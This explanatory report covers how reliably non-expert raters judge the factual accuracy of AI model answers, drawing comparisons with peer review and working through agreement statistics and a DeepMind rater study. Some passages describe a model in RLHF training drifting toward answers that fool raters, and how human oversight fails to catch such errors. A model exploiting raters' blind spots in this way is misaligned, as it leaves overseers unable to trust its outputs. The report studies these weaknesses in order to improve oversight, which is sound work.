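# How reliably non-expert raters can judge whether model answers are factually correct

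## Why human correctness labels matter, and why peer review is a useful comparison

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay thousands of people to judge the models' answers, including whether they are true. Developers use these judgments, called labels, to train and test models, so a rater's mistake can affect a model's behaviour or its test score. Many raters have no training in the subjects they judge. Their mistakes matter more as models improve, because a model that can answer questions beyond its raters' knowledge can make errors they will not notice.

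Peer review is similar to rating model answers in that researchers judge other researchers' claims without repeating the work. Studies of how well they do this began long before chatbots existed. That research can fill gaps in the direct tests of raters, as long as we account for the differences between the two jobs.

### One answer, from question to label

In a hypothetical case, a person asks a chatbot which chemotherapy doctors offer for bladder cancer, and the model writes a 500-word answer. The developer sends the exchange to a contractor, whose rater has no medical training and 15 minutes to judge it. She reads the answer, searches the web for a few of its claims, and marks it as accurate. If the answer named the wrong drug, she has made a false acceptance by marking a wrong answer as accurate. Marking a correct answer as inaccurate would have been a false rejection.

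Real working conditions come close to this. For a Guardian investigation, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the investigation in full. One worker described seeing a prompt with two sample responses, choosing the one that best fitted the guidelines, and rating it for factuality (whether it is true) and groundedness (whether it cites accurate sources). Another worker's time limit was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. One rater, a writer by trade, had to enter details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer into a Google product, though she was not an expert on the subject.

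Other raters then judge the same case, and those who disagree meet to settle on a verdict. A worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer, so a label that two raters agreed on may reflect only one rater's judgment.

Raters at GlobalLogic could once decline questions beyond their knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor without a scientific background could skip. Google withdrew that option in December 2024, according to internal documents that TechCrunch saw and that Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* also describes. Contractors then had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Their ratings may be very weak evidence about the parts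 they didn't understand, such as whether a drug dose is correct.

The label can then be used to measure a model or to train one, and neither use requires a doctor to see the answer about bladder cancer. A measurement might be the share of a model's answers that raters marked as correct. Google told the Guardian that it uses its ratings for measurement and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Other developers use workers' verdicts in training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their models, quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as saying that its data workers select preferred outputs to train models on those preferences.

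### Correct answers and preferred answers

A correctness label is a verdict that an answer, or a single claim in it, is right or wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, collected such labels from human raters. Each rater saw one sentence from a Gemini response, researched it online and labelled it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. The researchers counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate, then compared the result with a gold label, the verdict that a study takes as true. As is common, the gold labels also came from people, whom the researchers describe as high-quality raters. A measured error rate therefore depends partly on who produced the gold labels.

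A preference label records which of two answers a rater likes better. Raters may prefer an answer because it is true, but also because of its clarity, tone or safety. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the alternative, and both may be false. Rating scales can also mix correctness with other qualities. Lambert gives an example of a five-point scale whose lowest mark means "incorrect or unhelpful", so a mark of one doesn't show whether the answer was false or just unhelpful.

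Whether a rater counts as an expert depends on the question. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how language-technology papers report on their annotators, separates people with specialised knowledge of the task, such as medical professionals, from people with some relevant background, such as students in a related field. It puts tasks that need only common knowledge in a separate category. Here, a non-expert rater is someone without training in the subject of the answer, however well educated otherwise. More than 70% of the workers behind an early Anthropic dataset had an undergraduate or master's degree, according to *Decoding Alignment*, but Anthropic picked them largely for being prolific and did not filter them by directly measuring label quality. Even GlobalLogic's better-paid "super raters", some of whom hold doctorates, get questions from outside their fields. One told Bansal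 that he had to fact-check answers on astrophysics and mathematics with "no knowledge" of either.

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM), a US advisory body, convened an expert panel to judge Gemini's answers about nutrition. NAM's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI* defines accuracy partly as alignment with the best available evidence and consistency with medical consensus. A rater can apply that standard only if she knows, or can find out, what the consensus is.

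### What developers do with the labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that made preference labels so valuable. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI established this method with InstructGPT in 2022.

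The reward model stands in for the raters, who could never read everything that a model writes during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls such models proxies of humans. The usual kind gives each answer a single score. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable under this formula. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and no particular score means "true". Developers can also train a reward model on correctness labels, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and it then learns to predict the probability that an answer is correct. If the labels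 come from people, it learns to predict which answers people judge correct. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons why these judgments can be wrong.

Computers can often check results in mathematics and programming, and AI models now do much of the rating that people used to do. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public. People still tend to set the standard that automated ratings are checked against. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators write a set of gold labels under a strict protocol, while language models produce "silver" labels in bulk. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels, test it against the gold ones, and send more examples for labelling where it does badly. A mistake in the gold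 set can then affect a much larger number of machine-made labels.

Scalable oversight aims to keep human supervision working when the AI is better at the task than the supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The phrase can also refer to supervising a very large number of outputs, so Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" when the problem is the AI's superior ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) outlines several approaches. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling hands parts of the judging to other trained models, which ultimately rely on human judgement. Process reward models score each step of a solution separately. Experts need such help too. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025)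 starts from tasks that exceed what any single expert can judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Most of these schemes still depend on a person's verdict at some point, and how good that verdict is remains uncertain.

### How peer review works

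At a scientific journal, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, often two or three. They write reports and recommend that the editor accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it, but the editor makes the decision.

Computer science relies more on conferences, which review thousands of papers at once on a fixed timetable. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, describes the process. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers consider these bids when assigning papers. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Authors can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters, and the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves. An area chair, a researcher who supervises a batch of submissions, then makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague.

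Grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) judge research that has not been done yet. At least three reviewers study each application and write critiques before the panel meets. The panel has about 20 people, and only the assigned reviewers read an application thoroughly, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, a guide from NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID. NIH's own guide of the same title, archived in 2017, says that discussion generally lasts 10 to 15 minutes, during which the other members skim the application. The final score still comes from the entire panel, according to NIH's *Information for Reviewers*, so most scorers rely on what a few colleagues tell them.

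Peer reviewers, like raters, redo little of the work they judge. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers of theoretical papers are "not expected to verify every line" of a proof, but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in the results. They also don't have to read the supplementary material. Like the rater with her 15 minutes, they have to decide which claims to check and take the rest on trust, and they can see how well a paper is written but can't observe the laboratory work behind it.

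Peer review also has a public record of tests, which commercial rating mostly lacks. Over several decades, researchers have given the same submission to separate groups of reviewers to see whether they agree, and have planted errors in manuscripts to see who catches them. NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing. For 2026, it planned to let every reviewer use an approved AI model on some papers but not on others.

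### Where the comparison bends

Peer reviewers differ from lay raters in four ways that bear on accuracy, and these pull in different directions.

Most peer reviewers know the field. NeurIPS asks reviewers who feel unqualified for a paper to tell the area chair right away so that someone else can take it, whereas Google's contractors were no longer allowed to skip the cardiology question. Reviewers' expertise should make them better judges than lay raters, so their error rate should be a rough lower bound on the lay raters' rate for claims of equal difficulty. But research papers are at the edge of what anyone knows, and many chatbot questions are not, so a raw comparison of error rates could show either group making more errors.

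Reviewers also have to judge importance. NeurIPS asks them about quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force since January 2025, reviewers give a project one score from 1 to 9 for importance and another for rigour and feasibility, and say whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient. An overall score reflects the project's likely influence on its field. Two reviewers can agree that a method is sound and still disagree about whether the work matters. Their disagreements therefore overstate how far they differ about facts, and raters who judge truth alone should look more consistent than reviewers do, though consistent raters can still be wrong. This difference applies only to correctness labels, because raters who choose the better of two answers also weigh qualities other than truth, much as reviewers do.

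A model in RLHF training also has far more chances than a scientist to adapt to its judges. Scientists learn what reviewers like, and they revise rejected papers and submit them elsewhere, but they get only a handful of verdicts a year. The model gets a score for answer after answer and shifts each time towards whatever scored well. This should make raters' errors more common than reviewers' errors, and more likely to be false acceptances, because training removes the kinds of wrong answer that raters catch and leaves the kinds they miss. Peer review may be becoming more like RLHF in this respect. NeurIPS warns reviewers who use its approved AI model that authors may have adjusted their text to get a favourable response from such a system.

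Search engines help raters check answers. Published guidelines list the standard drugs for bladder cancer, while no reference work can confirm a theorem proved last month. When a reliable source exists and a rater has the time to find it and the background to understand it, she should do better than a reviewer facing a new result. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues worked under favourable conditions of this sort, checking single sentences with access to the web. The advantage should be largest for short factual claims and smaller for a long chain of reasoning, a new piece of software, or advice that depends on the details of one patient's case, where a search may return relevant pages that don't settle the question.

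## What agreement between raters can prove about accuracy

Measuring a rater's accuracy requires gold labels, which are expensive and unavailable for some questions. Many projects therefore check whether their raters agree with each other. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the usual routine in language technology in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. A team writes guidelines, has two or more people label the same sample separately, and measures how often they agree. Once they agree often enough, one person labels each remaining item. The routine assumes that people who agree are probably right, and simple arithmetic shows when that assumption fails.

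### Measures of agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers. Both accept 70 and both reject 10. They differ on the other 20, with each rater accepting 10 that the other rejects. Their agreement rate, A, is 80%.

Some of that agreement would happen even if neither had read the answers. Each rater accepts 80 of the 100. If they had picked their 80 at random, both would accept an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement, C, is 68%. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, credit Jacob Cohen with introducing the standard correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is the raters' lead over chance, divided by the largest lead they could have had:

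κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had accepted only 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

When raters give scores, such as 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form,

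ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters on the same item).

If the variance is 1 between items and 2 between raters scoring the same item, the ICC is 1/3, so a third of the variance in scores comes from the items. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014) reports an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of journal reviewers. If two raters accept the same share of answers, and acceptance is scored as 1 and rejection as 0, the ICC and kappa are almost equal.

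### The ceiling that disagreement sets

When two raters disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they judge N answers with an agreement rate of A, their (1 − A)N disagreements contain (1 − A)N mistakes, whatever the truth is. At best they make no mistakes on the answers where they agree. They gave 2N verdicts between them, so their average error rate is at least (1 − A)/2, and

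mean accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2.

Two raters who agree on 80% of answers can average at most 90% accuracy. One might be right every time and the other 80% of the time, but we can't tell which is which from their agreement rate alone.

At worst, both raters are wrong wherever they agree, and their mean accuracy is (1 − A)/2, or 10% in this example. The possible range is therefore 10% to 90%. It widens as agreement rises, from exactly 50% for raters who never agree to anywhere between 0% and 100% for raters who always agree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to design alarms for AI judges. If a user requires two judges to be perfect, a single disagreement sets off the alarm, but no amount of agreement proves that they meet the standard.

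The ceiling also holds when there are more than two labels, because at least one of two differing verdicts must be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel cites an 80% agreement rate among people comparing chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a test set where a judge can prefer either answer or call a tie. If every comparison had one correct verdict, which is doubtful for preferences, those people could average at most 90% accuracy. A developer who wants correctness labels that are 95% accurate on average needs raters who agree at least 90% of the time, but raters who agree that often may still be far less accurate.

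### Estimating accuracy from kappa

Getting from a ceiling to an estimate requires assumptions about how raters make mistakes. The simplest version has two raters who are each right with probability p. They are as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one, half of the answers are right, and one rater's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

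A = p² + (1 − p)².

Each rater accepts half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5. Putting both values into the formula for kappa gives

κ = (A − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p² + 2(1 − p)² − 1 = (2p − 1)².

For raters who do better than chance, p is therefore (1 + √κ)/2. A kappa of 0.17, the average for journal reviewers, implies an accuracy of about 71%, although accuracy is less clearly defined for reviewers, who mostly judge merit. The equation has a second solution, 29%, because raters with that accuracy would agree equally often. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who always gave the wrong answer would have a perfect kappa.

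| Kappa | Agreement rate | Estimated accuracy | Highest possible mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 58.5% | 70.6% | 79.3% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 81.6% | 85% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 88.7% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 94.7% | 95% |

Small samples make these estimates rough. An agreement rate of 80% on 100 answers has a margin of error of about eight points, so the estimated accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Passonneau and Carpenter note that researchers rarely report such margins.

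The estimate can also be far too low when most answers are right. Suppose two independent raters are each 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers. If half of the answers are right, their kappa is 0.64 and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 90%. If 95% of the answers are right, the raters still agree on 82%, but each now marks 86% of the answers as right, so chance agreement rises to about 76%. Kappa drops to 0.25 and the formula gives 75%, though the raters are still 90% accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the same problem, known as the paradox of kappa. Their example has a kappa of −0.053, but it exaggerates the drop by treating 90% accuracy as 90% agreement.

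### When raters share a mistake

The most important assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and that 20 of those are polished, confident and full of plausible citations. Two raters both accept all 20 as correct. On the other 80 answers, each rater is 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent. They agree on about 86% of the 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.67. The formula gives an accuracy of 91% for each rater, but their actual accuracy is 72%, and most of their mistakes are wrong answers they accepted as correct.

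Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret votes are still correlated if voters share evidence, concepts or working conditions. Two raters who use the same search engine may find the same mistaken web page, and two raters with 15 minutes each may both skip the claim that takes longest to check. Discussion can strengthen the correlation, as in the GlobalLogic meetings where one rater pressed another into agreeing.

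Hard items have a similar effect. In one set of texts that Passonneau and Carpenter mention, several of the people marking names missed the same difficult ones. When two people missed the same name, that counted as agreement.

Consistent mistakes can be common in AI models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models from two developers on financial questions, varying each question in several ways to see whether the answer changed. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in about three-quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. A model agreeing with itself is a more extreme case than two people agreeing, but a project that checked only the inconsistent answers would have missed most of the errors.

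### Majority votes

Developers often collect several labels for an answer and go with the majority. The case for doing so dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem. If every voter has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters err independently, then a majority of an odd number of voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With five voters, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

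P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five voters are right. For raters who are 75.1% accurate, the three terms are about 0.263, 0.396 and 0.239, which add up to 90%. A majority of three such raters would be right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine would be right 95% of the time. If each rater is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a majority is less accurate than a single rater. A majority of five raters who are each 40% accurate is right only 32% of the time.

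Jain and colleagues found that their human raters were 75.1% accurate on average, but the majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per item, was only 80.6% accurate. That gain is little more than a third of what five independent raters should have produced, and smaller than three would have produced.

Correlated errors are one likely reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured their effect in a panel of nine AI models. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli recorded each model's mistakes and calculated how strongly they correlated between models. If the average correlation is φ, then k judges carry as much information as

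k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was 72% accurate, almost the same as its best single member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time and not the 99.99% that independence would predict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss in a different panel, where ten AI judges were worth about 3.5. People may make more varied mistakes than models trained on much the same text, so these figures can't simply carry over to human raters.

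Uneven difficulty could produce most of the gap in the human study even if the raters had no contact and shared no habits. If 70% of the sentences are easy and each rater is 90% accurate on them, and 30% are misleading and each rater is 40% accurate on them, a single rater averages 75%. A majority of five independent raters gets 99% of the easy sentences and 32% of the misleading ones right, or 79% overall. Adding more raters lowers that figure. A very large group would get all the easy sentences right and all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy would be 70%, below that of a single rater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general rule that a huge group is right about as often as the evidence points the right way.

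Difficulty and correlated error are hard to separate, because items that mislead everyone also make everyone's mistakes coincide. Kohli tried to separate them by sorting items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the 100 people disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what misleads an AI model, and a question that fooled nearly everyone would be classed as easy because people agreed on the answer.

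The scoring of ties may account for a few more points. Jain and colleagues marked a sentence as inaccurate when its votes were tied. Six independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would split three to three on 13% of sentences. If 80% of the sentences were accurate, marking every tie as inaccurate would get only a fifth of the ties right, while a coin toss would get half. This would lower accuracy by about four points on sentences with six ratings. The published averages don't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

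### Averaged scores

For scores, the counterpart of the jury theorem is a formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of ρ, measured for example by the ICC, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Bornmann reports an ICC of 0.34 for journal reviewers. At that level, the average of two reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.51, and the average of five has 0.72. Reaching 0.8 would take eight reviewers, far more than a journal usually asks.

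Reliability here means that a second group of raters, drawn the same way, would give similar averages, not that those averages are close to the truth. A score can be split into the item's real quality, an error that all raters share about that item, and each rater's own noise. Averaging reduces only the noise. If real quality and shared error each have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 2, the ICC is 0.5, and ten raters reach a reliability of 0.91. Their average still has a correlation of only 0.67 with real quality, and adding more raters could not raise it above 0.71.

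The Spearman-Brown formula has the same form and denominator as Kohli's, but a high correlation is desirable in the first and undesirable in the second. Spearman-Brown uses the correlation between raters' scores, which is high when raters respond to the same real differences, while Kohli's formula uses the correlation between their mistakes. Without gold labels, we can observe only the scores, so we can't tell how much of their correlation comes from shared knowledge and how much from shared error.

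### Estimating error rates without gold labels

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. The problem came from medicine, where doctors who recorded the same patient's history didn't always agree.

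The method starts with a provisional verdict for each item, such as the majority vote. From these verdicts it estimates what share of all items are wrong, and how often each rater accepts wrong items and rejects correct ones. It uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is wrong, giving more weight to the raters who now look more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

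Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example that shows how the result can overturn a majority. In terms of correctness labels, suppose that 20% of answers are wrong. Rater 1 rejects 75% of wrong answers but also 40% of right ones. For rater 2 the figures are 65% and 30%, and for rater 3 they are 90% and 20%. Raters 1 and 2 reject an answer and rater 3 accepts it. The two possibilities then have these weights:

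- answer wrong: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- answer right: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the answer is wrong is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters rejected it. This is because most answers are right, raters 1 and 2 often reject right answers, and rater 3 rarely accepts wrong ones.

Without outside information, estimating accuracy from agreement on yes/no labels requires at least three raters. Two raters can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of wrong answers and two error rates for each rater. With three raters, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Most of the raters must also be better than chance, or the estimates may be reversed, with bad raters appearing to be good ones.

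Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced word-meaning labels, with up to 25 per item. It assigned labels with high confidence to most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. But that confidence is the model's own estimate and depends on its assumptions.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the key assumption that raters' responses are independent once the true label is fixed. Raters who are misled by the same cue violate it. If four raters accept a polished but false answer and a fifth rejects it, a method that infers accuracy from agreement will probably label the answer correct and lower its estimate of the fifth rater's accuracy. With enough such answers, it will give less weight to the one person who was catching the errors. In Kohli's panel, Dawid and Skene's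 method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that a rater labels an item correctly, 1 / (1 + e^−αβ), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and half the time on one with an easiness of 0. This helps with items on which raters split. When raters are unanimous, their votes look the same whether the answer was easy to judge or deceptive, and only outside evidence, such as an expert's check, can settle which it was.

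### When wrong answers are rare

A rater's accuracy can be a poor guide to their value, even when it is measured correctly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A rater catches 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater rejects | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Rater accepts | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

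The rater gives 30 + 855 = 885 correct verdicts, for an accuracy of 88.5%. Accepting every answer unread would be 95% accurate. Of the rater's 125 rejections, only 30, or 24%, are of wrong answers. Because right answers far outnumber wrong ones, a small rate of false rejection produces more mistakes than a large rate of false acceptance.

To beat blanket acceptance on accuracy, the rater has to make fewer than 50 mistakes. She misses 20 wrong answers, which leaves room for fewer than 30 false rejections among 950 right answers. Her false-rejection rate must therefore be below 30/950, or about 3.2%. In general, if a share w of answers is wrong and the rater catches a share s of those, her false-rejection rate must be below

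ws / (1 − w).

If 20% of answers are wrong, a rater who catches 60% of the wrong ones can reject up to 15% of the right ones before becoming less accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If 1% are wrong, the limit is 0.6%. As models make fewer errors, raters have to reject a much smaller share of right answers to match the accuracy of accepting everything.

But accepting everything catches no errors, and accuracy treats a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad, which they rarely are. Rejecting a correct answer about chemotherapy might lead to a second check, while accepting a wrong one could put the wrong drug in front of a patient. Suppose a missed error does c times as much harm as a false rejection. If each false rejection counts as one unit of harm, accepting everything does 50c units and using the rater does 20c + 95. Using the rater therefore does less harm if 30c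 is more than 95, or c is above about 3.2. It also lowers the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 5% to 2.3%.

The same reasoning applies to combining two raters like her. If they err independently and an answer fails only when both reject it, they catch 18 of the 50 wrong answers and falsely reject about 10 right ones, which brings accuracy to almost 96%. If one rejection is enough, they catch 42 but falsely reject about 180, and accuracy falls to 81%. The less accurate rule is still the better choice when a missed error is more than about seven times as bad as a false rejection.

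## Non-expert raters tested against known answers

The most direct way to measure raters' accuracy is to give them AI answers whose correctness is already known and count their mistakes. These studies have produced very different results. People who checked single sentences with a search engine were right about three-quarters of the time, while people who only read short answers caught fewer than a third of the subtle fabrications. On graduate-level science questions, skilled people with web access did little better than guessing.

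### Sentences from Gemini's answers

Jain and colleagues ran the test closest to a developer's rating work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

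The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a short tutorial and a quiz, the raters checked the sentences online, with the full answer in view. The first wave had 475 raters, who each checked about 25 sentences an hour. As reported earlier, they were 75.1% accurate individually and 80.6% accurate by majority vote.

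An AI checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on worked examples from skilled raters, scored 87.7% on the same sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, and its final verdict was the most common one among the attempts that followed the required format.

Some of the mistakes counted against the human raters were answers of "can't confidently assess", which the researchers scored as wrong. The 75.1% therefore understates how often raters were right when they gave a verdict. In a real project, a developer could send the sentences raters were unsure about to someone else.

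The gold labels may contain errors too. Suppose 5% of them were wrong and the raters' mistakes were independent of those errors. A rater with a true accuracy of p would match the gold label with probability 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p). Setting this to 0.751 gives a true accuracy of about 78%, and the same correction raises the AI checker's accuracy to about 92%. But if the same web pages misled both the ordinary raters and the trained ones, the measured accuracy would be too high. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the gold labels themselves and found them very accurate.

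The majority-vote figure is less certain than the individual one because the study's main text gives 80.6%, while an appendix gives 84.7% for the first wave. If the appendix is right, voting added almost ten points instead of five and a half, and raters' errors overlapped less than the lower figure suggests.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI checker's verdict on some sentences changed from one attempt to the next, and the researchers used this variation to divide the work. They defined the checker's confidence as the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. If 24 of 30 valid attempts gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 80%.

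The AI checker's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On these, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638 gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either alone.

These figures also imply that on the 1,638 confident sentences, which people didn't need to judge, the AI checker was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. Both did worse on the 280 doubtful sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the human majority's by only 11. Because there were so few doubtful sentences, the human majority's 10.8-point lead on them added only about 30 correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the whole set.

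Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. The method also can't catch mistakes the AI makes on every attempt, because no person sees a sentence when all the attempts agree.

### Evidence helped, verdicts misled

The researchers next tested whether people would judge the doubtful sentences better if they could see the AI checker's work. They ran ten experiments in parallel, each with a different group of raters, averaging 72 people per group. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw a short debate made up of two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate.

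Only one display clearly raised raters' overall accuracy. It showed search results and selected quotations but left out the AI's conclusions, and raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI checker was right shows how this display differed from a fuller one.

| What raters saw | AI checker right | AI checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
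|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The loss shows over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong verdict when the person would have done better alone. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance, but less. Both the tutorial and the screen warned raters that the AI could be wrong.

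Search results without the selected quotations made little difference, and raters who saw them scored 68.7%. The debate group scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the unaided group. It didn't over-rely on the AI, but it also didn't benefit when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debates, which had twice as much text as the next longest display.

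In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided raters scored 68.9% with this bonus, not significantly more than the 67.3% they scored without it. Their accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. If quotations had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and if none had an effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 19% of the time. The corresponding chance for the fall in accuracy among raters who saw reasoning and verdicts was below 0.1%.

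### When the raters had more practice

To collect enough votes per sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotations experiment and opened it to everyone in the pool, including people who had taken part before. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first wave, when raters had neither the quotations nor the practice. A third wave with the same pool helps separate the effects of quotations and practice. Unaided raters now averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when their majority vote decided the doubtful sentences, and 90.5% when raters also saw the quotations. Most of the apparent benefit of the quotations may therefore have come from raters' greater experience. Showing raters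 the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Selection could also explain it, because raters could choose whether to return, and the better ones may have been more likely to. Comparing the average of each wave can't distinguish learning from a change in who took part.

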